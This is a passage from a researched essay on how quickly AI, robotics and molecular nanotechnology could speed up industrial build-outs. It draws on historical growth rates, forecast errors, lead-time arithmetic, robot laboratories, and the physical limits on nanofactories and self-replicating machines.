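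Smil's figures measure market share, which makes them less relevant to an industrial explosion than they may seem. A new fuel gains share by displacing an old one, but a build-out that mostly adds capacity doesn't have to wait for old plants to wear out. Some countries have also changed much faster than the world average. In France, nuclear power's share of electricity rose from about 24% in 1980 to 65% in 1985. Grubler's point about interdependence is a stronger objection, because new capacity needs roads, ports and power lines just as replacements do.

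### Small units and large plants

Wilson and colleagues compare "granular" technologies, which are small, cheap per unit and made in large numbers, with "lumpy" ones such as nuclear power stations. They find that granular energy technologies generally spread faster, fall in cost faster and wear out sooner, so owners replace them with better versions more often. In data on 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to increase with project size for hydro, nuclear and thermal plants but decrease with size for solar and wind farms.

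The link between size and speed is weak, though. Wilson and colleagues measure speed as the time a technology takes to go from 1% to 50% of its market, and the cost of a single unit accounts for only 22% of the variation in that time. Cars are small, but they were the slowest technology in the comparison because they needed new roads and changed how people lived. China's steelworks are large, yet output doubled in under five years because companies built many of them at once.

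The advantage of small units also doesn't extend to every industry. Wilson and colleagues found no small-unit substitute for steel or cement manufacturing. In an automated build-out, production of panels, batteries and robots would probably grow much faster than the capacity of the furnaces and kilns that supply their materials. Once stockpiles and spare capacity ran out, those large plants would limit the pace of the whole build-out. Small units also need shared infrastructure, as the solar industry found in 2026.

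### The record of official forecasts

In 2000 the IEA expected the world to have 18 GW of solar power by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The actual total was about 760 GW, more than 40 times as much. The IEA kept underestimating solar in later forecasts. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the agency's outlook. Each edition started from the latest installation figures and projected that yearly installations would stay about the same. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's forecast of renewable additions for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier.

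Researchers at LUT University in Finland checked the International Energy Agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and reported the results in pv magazine. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar power were far too low. Even the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040, a level the world roughly reached by 2025.

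Part of the error comes from reading these projections as predictions. Many of the IEA's scenarios assume that governments adopt no new policies, and a net-zero scenario describes one way to meet a target. But the solar projections were also far too low because they assumed steady yearly additions, while solar power was growing by more than a quarter each year. The same assumption caused little error in the demand projections because total demand changes slowly.

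The critics can be wrong too. The LUT researchers expect installations to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. In October 2025, pv magazine reported that the IEA expected installations to slow slightly from 2026 because of policy changes in China and the United States. The agency was right about the direction and the cause. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the agency's latest forecast is for almost 4,800 GW of renewables to be added between 2026 and 2031. That averages 800 GW a year, the same as in 2025, so the agency is again assuming little growth in yearly additions.

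Forecasts of nuclear power, by contrast, were too high. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts worldwide by 2000, but the world had only about 350. The agency had extrapolated from a period of rapid growth just before orders collapsed. Forecasters can guard against both overestimates and underestimates by projecting one case in which recent growth continues and another in which yearly additions stay flat, then asking which limits would keep additions flat.

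### How far the past carries over

All of these build-outs relied on human labour, and robots that could do every job would remove that limit. American arms makers could hire from about eight million people unemployed in 1940, a reserve that a country can use only once. Trained workers were also scarce, which caused delays that robots could mostly avoid by copying skills from one another.

China's experience suggests that plentiful labour isn't enough for yearly doublings. Chinese companies could draw on hundreds of millions of low-paid workers, and the country invested more than 40% of its GDP for much of the period in the table. Steel output still took nearly five years to double. Binder's model gives a doubling time of two to three years when households consume a broadly similar share of output. Some of the difference is because much of China's investment went into housing and roads, which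 don't produce machines. An economy organised for maximum growth would build more machinery plants, but someone would have to decide to build them instead of housing.

The wartime cases also depended on existing factories. Car makers switched to making engines, tanks and aircraft parts within months, but new plants took longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and needed until 1944 to reach its target of one aircraft an hour, even with the government's full support. Automated builders might shorten that time considerably, but an economy that keeps doubling soon runs out of existing factories to convert.

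Even with advanced AI, steelmakers would start from the world's present output of 1.85 billion tonnes a year. Doubling that in a single year would take an increase 35 times as large as the one Chinese steelmakers averaged between 2000 and 2013, which was 53 million tonnes a year. The fast growth of batteries and aircraft is therefore a poor precedent for steel. It shows only that factories can grow that quickly when they are a small part of the economy and can buy what they need from the rest.

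Solar power's past growth also stayed well below the limit set by its energy payback time. With payback times of 1 to 1.6 years, growing at the recent rate of about 0.25 a year uses 25% to 40% of the energy that solar farms produce. Doubling every year would use 69% to 110%, so at the upper end builders would need power from other sources or panels that take less energy to make.

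## Judging how much AI shortens each step

In past build-outs, people planned, tested, approved and built every plant. AI speeds up these kinds of work by very different amounts, so an estimate has to treat them separately. If a share *f* of a lead time goes *k* times as fast, the new lead time, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*.

If planning takes 20% of a project's lead time and AI does it ten times as fast, the lead time falls to 82% of what it was (80% + 2%). Instant planning would only reduce it to 80%. This calculation follows Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

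### Dividing up a mine's lead time

In a study by Bonakdarpour and colleagues, copper mines took an average of 16.2 years to go from discovery to production, including 2.4 years of construction. The study doesn't separate thinking, testing and waiting, so this table's division of the other 13.8 years among them is an assumption. Thinking covers geological interpretation, mine design and paperwork. Testing covers drilling and trials of the ore, and waiting covers permits, finance and disputes.

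| Cumulative changes | Thinking | Testing | Waiting | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| AI thinks ten times as fast | 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 13.5 |
| AI halves the time spent on testing | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Robots build twice as fast | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Governments and lenders decide twice as fast | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.9 |

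Thinking ten times as fast saves 2.7 years. Merely halving the waiting time saves 2.9.

The formula applies only when the steps follow one another. If a three-year permit review runs alongside two years of drilling, faster drilling saves no time. The formula also covers how long one project takes, not how many projects a company can run. AI might let a mining company study a hundred deposits at once, which would eventually produce more mines. The first mine would open sooner only if the wider search found a deposit that was easier to develop.

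### What extra intelligence adds

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) treats intelligence as an input to production, like labour or land. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. Intelligence adds little when something else limits progress, just as extra pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

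He lists five things that could limit even millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners and 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Experiments and machines run at their own speed, data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits also slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, it might invent a faster experiment to replace a slow one.

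Amodei applies this mainly to biology, where he thinks having more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, partly because some discoveries could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Titanium is less hopeful by the same test, because its producers have looked for a better process and failed to find one.

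Adding researchers has also brought disappointing returns. Economic Innovation Group notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. Keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. Ten times as much research, even if very good AI does it, may therefore produce much less than ten times the progress.

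### Predicting new materials

Materials research gives the best evidence so far on Amodei's question, because AI now does much of the thinking and robots do some of the testing. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected a commercial AI agent to their database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the agent rejected one candidate, chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made only once, and planned how to make it. This single run doesn't show how often such plans are good.

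Checking a plan like this requires a laboratory and often takes weeks. Suppose a researcher would need two 40-hour weeks to do what the agent did, and the laboratory work takes four weeks. The agent is then about 1,100 times as fast as the researcher, but it only shortens the project from six weeks to four.

The thinking also has to be right. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its AI system for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable. Chemists call a compound stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found little evidence that the proposed compounds were at once new, credible and useful. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by all its claims. According to Pires and colleagues, typical errors in calculations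 of stability are about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable.

The most direct way to test predicted compounds is to try to make them. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, took 34 predictions from three large public databases and melted the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three attempts produced a new compound with a structure that at least one database had predicted. In 11 others, the elements mixed at random instead of taking their predicted places, and another 11 separated into several substances.

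Success rates vary widely between types of material. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, an earlier group that searched one well-understood chemical family made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, while another group that tried sulphides and selenides made none of 15. Each of the 34 compounds was also tried with only one production method, and some might form by another. Still, a list of 380,000 predictions is a poor measure of progress if testing them takes years and most fail. Better filters would help. All three successes had a low predicted risk of random mixing, which a computer model can estimate from the chemical formula alone.

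### What robot laboratories have achieved

Researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, are trying to shorten the testing. Their robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces and identify the products with X-rays, while software chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

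Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They judged that about two-thirds were more likely to be known compounds in which some elements mix at random. In a 2026 *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team said that "new" had meant new to its prediction software, not necessarily to science. The team reduced the count to 36 of 57 after finding four results inconclusive and removing a compound that had been in the software's training data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that this dispute is separate from the one over GNoME, which concerned predictions rather than laboratory samples.

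The correction affects the claim that the A-Lab made discoveries more than the claim that it worked fast. The robots tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of the recipes produced their target. The A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were slow. It heated its samples for only four hours, and two more targets formed when researchers reground the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures.

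Heating takes even longer in a newer version of the laboratory, built for materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. Weighing, mixing, grinding and preparing a sample for X-rays take 76 minutes in total. For a single sample, *f* for the robots' work is therefore just under 6%, and infinitely fast robots would save about an hour and a quarter out of more than 22 hours.

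More furnaces would let the laboratory process more samples, but each sample would take just as long. Its two furnaces each hold six samples, so it can heat 12 every 21 hours. With six furnaces it could heat 36, but grinding and preparing that many at 37 minutes each would take 22 hours and become the slowest step.

AI agents also chose which compositions Fei and colleagues tried. Only one of the first 75 samples the agents proposed (1.33%) met the team's targets for both purity and lithium-ion conductivity, compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). That increase could easily be chance.

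*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of how much researchers can reduce the number of experiments by letting software choose them. In the median comparison, researchers using the software needed a sixth as many experiments to reach the same result. Most of the studies replayed old data rather than running new experiments, and they usually compared the software with random choices, which are easier to beat than a skilled chemist's.

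Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose random testing needs 60 samples and AI needs ten. The two furnaces could heat 60 samples in five cycles, or a little over four days. If the AI needs each result before it can choose the next sample, its ten samples take ten cycles, or almost nine days. AI saves materials either way, but it saves time only if it can choose samples in batches or if random testing would need many more samples.

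### From a sample to an industry

A new steel or cement still needs years of development after the first useful sample. Turning a laboratory discovery into a commercial product typically takes 10 to 20 years, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). If the whole process takes 15 years and discovery takes three of them, making discovery ten times faster reduces the total to 12.3 years. Most of the possible savings are in the later work of scaling up production, proving that the product lasts and persuading customers to trust it.

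Rainbow, another robot laboratory, shows how quickly a suitable material can be tested. It carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals and then scaled up production 30-fold. But going from one gram to one tonne is a million-fold increase, and a large batch heats, cools and mixes differently from a small one. Engineers usually build a pilot plant to find the problems this causes, which brings back the delays of construction.

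Durability tests are even harder to shorten. Showing that a solar panel can last a year outdoors takes a year of normal exposure. Heat and strong light can speed up ageing, but somebody has to check that they cause the same damage as real weather. AI could help select only the most promising panels for testing, so that fewer of these long trials fail.

Faster measurements could replace some slow ones. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) propose that an AI estimate a metal's tensile strength from a quick hardness test and request the slower test only when the estimate is uncertain. They are still building the laboratory and report no results. They note that the shortcut fails when hidden pores weaken a metal without affecting its hardness.

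### Finding ore

KoBold Metals, a Californian company founded in 2018, uses AI to decide where to drill, based on old maps, drilling records and new surveys. Its best-known project is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia. Before KoBold bought into the project in 2022, earlier owners had already drilled the deposit and estimated that it held 247 million tonnes of ore with more than 3.6% copper, about seven times the average grade of copper ore today. AI therefore didn't find the deposit, though it may have improved the later drilling. Even with AI, KoBold has talked of starting production in the early 2030s, about a decade after it bought in.

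Most public evidence for AI in mineral exploration comes from companies that sell it or use it to raise money. Independent researchers could test it by having AI and experienced geologists choose drilling sites in the same district, then publishing every result, including the misses. They should also report the metres drilled per discovery, since a company that drills more holes will find more ore with any method.

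Even a large improvement in discovery wouldn't shorten the 16.2-year lead time above, because that average is measured from the discovery of the ore. Better exploration would give miners more deposits to choose from, including richer ones that need less digging. AI shortens the lead time only if it reduces the years of drilling and study that follow. Even if software gives a high-confidence estimate of a deposit, a company has to drill many holes to measure it well enough for a bank to lend against it.

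### Running existing plants better

AI control can raise output without a new plant. Google said in 2016 that DeepMind's software had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. In later live tests at two other facilities, DeepMind researchers measured savings of 9% and 13% compared with the existing controls. The later figures are more reliable because they come from a direct comparison. However, cooling a building is much simpler than running a blast furnace.

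In chemicals, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let AI control a distillation column for 35 days in 2022. They later reported that the column used about 40% less steam than when operators adjusted it by hand. This is their own figure for a single column, and it is weak evidence of what AI would save in plants that already have good automatic controls. Suppliers of software for cement kilns and steel furnaces usually advertise savings of a few per cent.

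An efficiency gain of a few per cent can be worth a lot of money, but it saves very little time in a fast-growing economy. If energy limited every steelworks and AI cut the energy needed per tonne by 5%, the same energy supply would produce about 5% more steel, or an extra 97 million tonnes a year at present world output. An industry doubling every 1.7 years would grow by that much in about six weeks. The gain is also largely a one-off, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows.

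### Permits and grid studies

Grid studies are mostly calculation, so computers can speed them up a great deal. In a pilot reported in 2025, software from Pearl Street took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken the grid operator MISO nearly two years. The software relies mainly on automation and a faster way of solving the grid's equations, rather than on a language model. Repeating a finished study is also easier than doing it the first time, because the list of projects and the input data are already settled.

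Suppose a power plant takes eight years from application to operation, about the average in the PJM region, and spends 15 months of that in the main studies. Doing the studies 70 times as fast, as in the pilot, would shorten the total to 6.8 years. Clearing the backlog could also shorten the wait before the studies start, but only if developers didn't respond by submitting more speculative projects.

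Environmental permitting involves less calculation and more fieldwork and argument. Between 2010 and 2018, American federal agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete an environmental impact statement. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing PermitAI, a set of AI tools that help agencies search past reviews and sort public comments. If drafting and searching take a fifth of the time and AI halves that, the agency finishes about five months sooner. A survey of nesting birds still has to wait for the nesting season, and the public still has a legal period in which to object. Opponents can also use AI, and may submit more objections as a result.

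### Robots at work on site

Mining has used robots on a large scale for longer than most heavy industries. Rio Tinto reported that each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia worked about 700 hours (8% of a year) more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, at 15% lower cost. Most of the extra hours come from not stopping for breaks and shift changes. People still maintain the trucks and handle much of the blasting and digging. The extra truck hours don't increase metal output if the mill that crushes the ore is already running at capacity.

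Construction robots can be quick at a single task. The Australian company FBR says its truck-mounted Hadrian X can lay up to 500 concrete blocks an hour. That is a top speed rather than an average over a whole building, and people still have to prepare the foundations and install the wiring, pipes and roof. Building sites also change daily, while a mine's haul road stays much the same for weeks.

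Solar farms suit robots better because crews repeat the same few movements thousands of times. In 2024 the power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts panels into place, and said it could cut installation time and cost by up to half. If placing panels takes a quarter of the construction time and the robot doubles the speed of that task, the site finishes 12.5% sooner. Most of the remaining time goes to other jobs, such as driving in the posts, digging cable trenches and connecting the wires. A developer who wants to halve the total time needs machines for those jobs as well.

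### How a gain shrinks downstream

Software development gives the clearest measurements of how a gain at one step affects the final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using three generations of tools together, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

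| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180% but releases by only 30%. People still had to review the code and decide what to publish. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of newly launched apps didn't rise.

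The time-splitting formula roughly shows why. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, coding must account for about 36% of the time behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

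The study is observational, and developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on past activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also warn that the numbers may not apply outside software, the field where generative AI is most advanced. In heavy industry, the gain could well shrink more between the first step and the last. An engineering firm that produces 17 times as many plant designs still needs people to check them for safety, and no design adds to output until somebody builds the plant.

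### If AI becomes much stronger

None of these results sets a limit on future AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes hundreds of millions of AI scientists working alongside today's ten million human ones, and cites an estimate that they could make a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But it predicts that their inability to act in the physical world would soon limit them, which would make robotics the most profitable business.

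Once thinking takes almost no time, speeding it up further adds little. In the mine example, raising the speed-up for thinking from 10 to 1,000 would save less than four months. Stronger AI would then have to help mainly by making other steps unnecessary. If it could predict reactions reliably enough to need three 21-hour rounds of heating instead of 30, a month of work would take less than three days with the same furnaces. Predictions are currently far less reliable than that, with three clear successes in 34 attempts. If they improved, one of the first signs would be fewer failed experiments per success.

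AI could also choose projects that avoid the slow steps. It might find a way to use aluminium where a factory now needs copper, or design a plant to fit a site that already has a permit and a power line. This is what Amodei means by finding ways around a limit. The formula doesn't account for such changes because it applies only when the project and its steps stay the same.

Projects that can't avoid those steps would spend a growing share of their time waiting for other people's decisions. Suppose AI eliminated the time spent on thinking and testing for the copper mine, and robots halved the construction time. The mine would still take seven years to open, and its owners would spend almost six of them waiting for permits, money or the end of a dispute.

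## Judging what nanotechnology would change

AI and robots would speed up the construction of familiar kinds of industrial plants. Nanotechnology might replace the plants themselves, but most of what is now called nanotechnology could not. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Eric Drexler, the American engineer who proposed molecular manufacturing, distinguishes it from "nanotechnology", a word that now often means largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices.

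### What existing nanotechnology can do

Engineers already use materials with features a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across in catalysts, membranes, coatings and batteries. A catalyst works only at its surface, and particles a tenth as wide have ten times the surface area for the same weight. This helps most when a scarce metal limits production. For example, the supply of iridium limits new electrolysers that need it to 20 gigawatts a year. A catalyst layer with a tenth as much iridium would raise that limit to 200 gigawatts a year without a new mine.

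Other gains soon run into physical limits. A modern desalination plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours to push a cubic metre of fresh water through its membranes. The physical minimum is about 1 kilowatt-hour if half of the seawater becomes fresh. A perfect membrane would therefore save at most two-thirds of the energy, and the plant would still need pumps, pipes and a power line. A coating that makes batteries last longer would help little during rapid growth, as with solar panels. Such improvements raise the output of existing plants but don't shorten the time needed to build more.

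### How molecular manufacturing would work

Drexler's proposal, set out in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), is for tiny machines that would work in a vacuum. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, they would position reactive fragments of molecules precisely enough for each to add a few chosen atoms at a chosen spot. A tool would press a fragment against the workpiece until it bonded, then pull away and collect another. The machines would control the reaction by controlling where molecules meet, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random.

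Small machines can do this quickly because their parts travel such short distances. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, discusses an arm designed by Drexler that contains 4 million atoms. Its tip moves 10 nanometres at 1 centimetre per second, so it can make a million movements a second. An industrial robot that moves its hand a metre at 1 metre per second makes one movement a second.

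Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's conclusion that parts a million times smaller work a million times as often and make a factory a million times as productive for its weight. This assumes that everything shrinks in proportion. If a machine of width *L* copies itself by assembling *n* parts, and moves each one about its own width at speed *v*, then

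copying time = *nL*/*v*,

so a machine half as wide takes half as long. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the same roughly linear relation.

Atoms don't shrink with the machine, however, so the number of atoms in it is proportional to *L*<sup>3</sup>. If the machine places them one at a time, its copying time is proportional to *L*<sup>4</sup>. Freitas estimates that the simplest self-contained assembler would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. An assembler ten times as wide would need 10,000 times as long, or about 12 days.

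Drexler's factory therefore uses a huge number of tiny machines for the chemistry and larger ones only to join finished pieces. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would weigh about a kilogram, have ten stages of progressively larger and slower machines, and copy itself in about an hour. Freitas cites a figure of about 1,000 seconds from the same book.

### A factory on a table

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes how such a factory might fit together. The design starts with a programmable fabricator 200 nanometres wide, which nobody has built. Even placing a million atoms per second, one fabricator would take more than a billion years to make a gram of material. The factory would therefore use more than 10<sup>17</sup> fabricators, each making one block of its own size.

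Machines would join eight blocks into one twice as wide, then join eight of those, and so on. After 19 steps the result is a diamond cube 10.5 centimetres wide that weighs 4 kilograms. If each step takes half as long as the next larger one and the last takes ten seconds, all 19 take less than 20 seconds, so making a product takes only slightly longer than the fabricator takes to make one block. Phoenix estimates that a block takes three hours, by scaling an earlier design, and calls the figure "plausible, though not defensible".

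The factory weighs 9.4 kilograms, so it could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Growing the first factory from a single fabricator would take at least 40 days, with each generation building a version twice as large. That estimate assumes every design works the first time. A week of debugging at each of the plan's 57 doublings would stretch the 40 days to 14 months.

The blogger selenite0 thinks the basic design could work but would need so much supporting infrastructure that it could not copy itself at that speed. The power supply alone supports this objection. The factory uses about 185 kilowatts, and Binder's thin solar panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, so the factory would need 4,600 square metres of panels. At 100 grams per square metre, they would weigh 460 kilograms, almost 50 times as much as the factory. The factory would need two weeks to make them.

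### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that such machines could never work. He argued that a manipulator would need several "fingers" to control the atoms around a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too thick to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. He and Drexler debated this in open letters printed in *Nanotechnology* (2003), a cover story in the chemists' trade magazine C&EN.

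Drexler replied that his machines need no such fingers and would bring one reactive molecule to one place, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the protein-building machines of cells) already do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of material that living things make. Outside water, he argued, pushing two molecules together rarely produces the intended reaction, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. Drexler responded that a factory would use rigid machinery in place of water and enzymes.

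The exchange ended without agreement. Cells show that molecular machines can build complicated things, but they use soft, water-based chemistry, so they are weak evidence that rigid diamond machinery would work. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a critical essay, argues that mechanical designs copied from larger machines may also not work as planned, because at this scale surfaces attract one another strongly and heat keeps every part shaking. According to the essay, these problems would probably be worst in ordinary conditions and milder in a cold, very high vacuum.

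In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems and calling for experiments. Estimates of how fast industry could change depend on those quantities.

### What experimenters have achieved

In 1989 researchers at IBM took about 22 hours to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a surface cooled almost to absolute zero. In 2008 a group in Osaka used a fine tip to swap individual atoms at room temperature and wrote two letters with 12 atoms in about an hour and a half. In 2016 researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by arranging about 8,000 gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms.

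The Osaka result counts against the strongest version of Smalley's argument, since mechanical pressure made chosen atoms change places. But a single layer of atoms on a surface is far from a working machine part. The gap in speed is even larger. To make one block, Phoenix's fabricator has to place 1.4 billion atoms in three hours, or 130,000 per second. At the Osaka group's rate of eight an hour, that would take 20,000 years. Automation has since sped up this kind of work, but as of 2026 nobody appears to have demonstrated a machine that builds its own parts this way.

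Supporters also disagree about which materials to start with. According to the same critical essay, Drexler would begin with soft materials like those in cells, while Freitas and Ralph Merkle prefer to build with diamond directly. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build a diamond nanofactory, now describes that goal in the past tense.

Advanced AI might find a faster way to develop nanotechnology. *Why we should think a little harder about what it takes* examines how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs as able as people, or a hundred times as fast. It identifies only one such public study for any technology, Binder's on solar design, and Binder excluded molecular manufacturing as too speculative. AI could certainly produce designs faster, but the missing evidence is about how real molecules behave under a tool, which someone has to measure or simulate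 very accurately.

### Limits that would remain

Even if the chemistry worked, manufacturers would still need the right elements, because "diamondoid" machines are only partly carbon. In the designs Freitas examined, carbon makes up 20–58% of the weight, silicon 4–53%, nitrogen 4–25% and sulphur 4–8%. If parts with this composition replaced all the world's steel at a tenth of the weight, manufacturers would need 185 million tonnes of material a year, including 7 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur.

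They would also need very pure supplies. If one atom in a billion were of the wrong kind, each of Phoenix's blocks would contain 1.4 wrong atoms on average, and only a quarter of the blocks would be perfect. Purification takes little energy in principle. Separating carbon dioxide from air requires at least about 1.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of carbon, while turning the carbon dioxide into diamond requires about 33 MJ. But purification would require building another plant.

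Phoenix estimates that the factory would lose 500 MJ as heat per kilogram of product, compared with the 13 MJ needed to make a kilogram of steel. The losses he lists add up to about 300 MJ, and the rest is a safety margin. Drexler expected about 100 MJ per kilogram, or as little as 0.1 MJ if nearly every step were reversible, but Freitas knew of no design that could reach the lower figure. If the carbon came from carbon dioxide, even a reversible machine would have to supply the 33 MJ per kilogram needed to separate it from the oxygen.

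All that lost energy has to leave the factory as heat. Phoenix would cool the table-top version with up to two litres per second of fluid carrying tiny capsules of ice. A plant making a million tonnes a year would give off 16 gigawatts of heat, about as much power as 16 large power stations generate. Larger designs also have less wall area relative to their volume, which leaves less room for power and raw material to enter. Freitas and Merkle suggest folding the intake surfaces, as the gut does.

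Natural radiation damages very small parts. Phoenix assumes that a cubic micrometre of machinery has a 3% chance of failing in a year. A cube five micrometres wide contains 125 cubic micrometres, so without spares it has a 98% chance of failing within the year. Each group of 8,192 working fabricators therefore has 4,930 spares, which adds 60% to the number of machines.

Transport needs would fall but not disappear. One table-top factory would take a month to make the parts for a one-tonne machine, and it would need at least a tonne of feedstock delivered. Local production would mostly replace shipments of finished goods with shipments of purified chemicals.

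### How fast self-copying machines could spread

Freitas studied the most extreme case, machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves. If a single replicator could copy itself about every 100 seconds, and its copies did the same with nothing to slow them, they would consume all life on Earth in about two hours. Real replicators would have to wait for scarce elements. For the designs Freitas examined, sulphur is the scarcest relative to need and could make copying up to 41 times slower, lengthening each 100-second cycle to as much as 68 minutes. Finney (2000), in *Re*, doubts that anyone could avoid such shortages by building a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone.

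Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas estimates that all living things weigh 5 trillion tonnes. At 100 MJ per kilogram, converting them would release 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. A planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more, so it would take 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 19 months, to radiate that energy. The table gives Freitas's results for hotter outcomes, starting from a simplified Earth at 8°C.

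| Average surface temperature | Shortest time at 100 MJ per kg | Shortest time at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Ordinary industry is far from this limit. By the simple formula above, six doublings of present energy use would cause about 0.8°C of direct warming. At 100 MJ per kilogram, that much energy could make 400 billion tonnes of products a year, four times what the world now extracts. Heat would therefore not stop molecular manufacturing from replacing today's industries, but it would stop production from doubling many times after that.

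The power supply would limit growth much sooner. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder argues that a nanotechnological system that stores power overnight and sends it across a country still needs batteries and long conductors. The strength of chemical bonds limits the batteries and electrical resistance limits the conductors, so the doubling time stays in the range of weeks. Only an economy that did everything next to its solar panels could avoid these limits, and Binder cannot rule out that its energy supply would double in several days.

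The table gives the limits for such a local system, in which each square metre of panel delivers 3.5 MJ a day.

| Panel weight per square metre | Energy per kg of panel | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 500 MJ | 14 days | 10 days |
| 100 g | 100 MJ | 2.9 days | 2 days |
| 10 g | 500 MJ | 1.4 days | 1 day |
| 10 g | 100 MJ | 7 hours | 5 hours |

Binder's panel, made by more conventional methods, takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it. The same panel built by Phoenix's method would take 12 times as long. Molecular manufacturing would expand the energy supply faster only if it made panels much thinner or used much less energy than Phoenix assumes. The last row also doesn't account for night, when panels without batteries deliver no power.

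### What living things show

Bacteria are the best proof that fast self-copying is possible. The quickest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and they have complete closure, meaning each one makes all its own parts from simple chemicals. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast growth could be in the third and last stage of the industrial explosion they describe, when machines at the atomic scale build almost anything. They think bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

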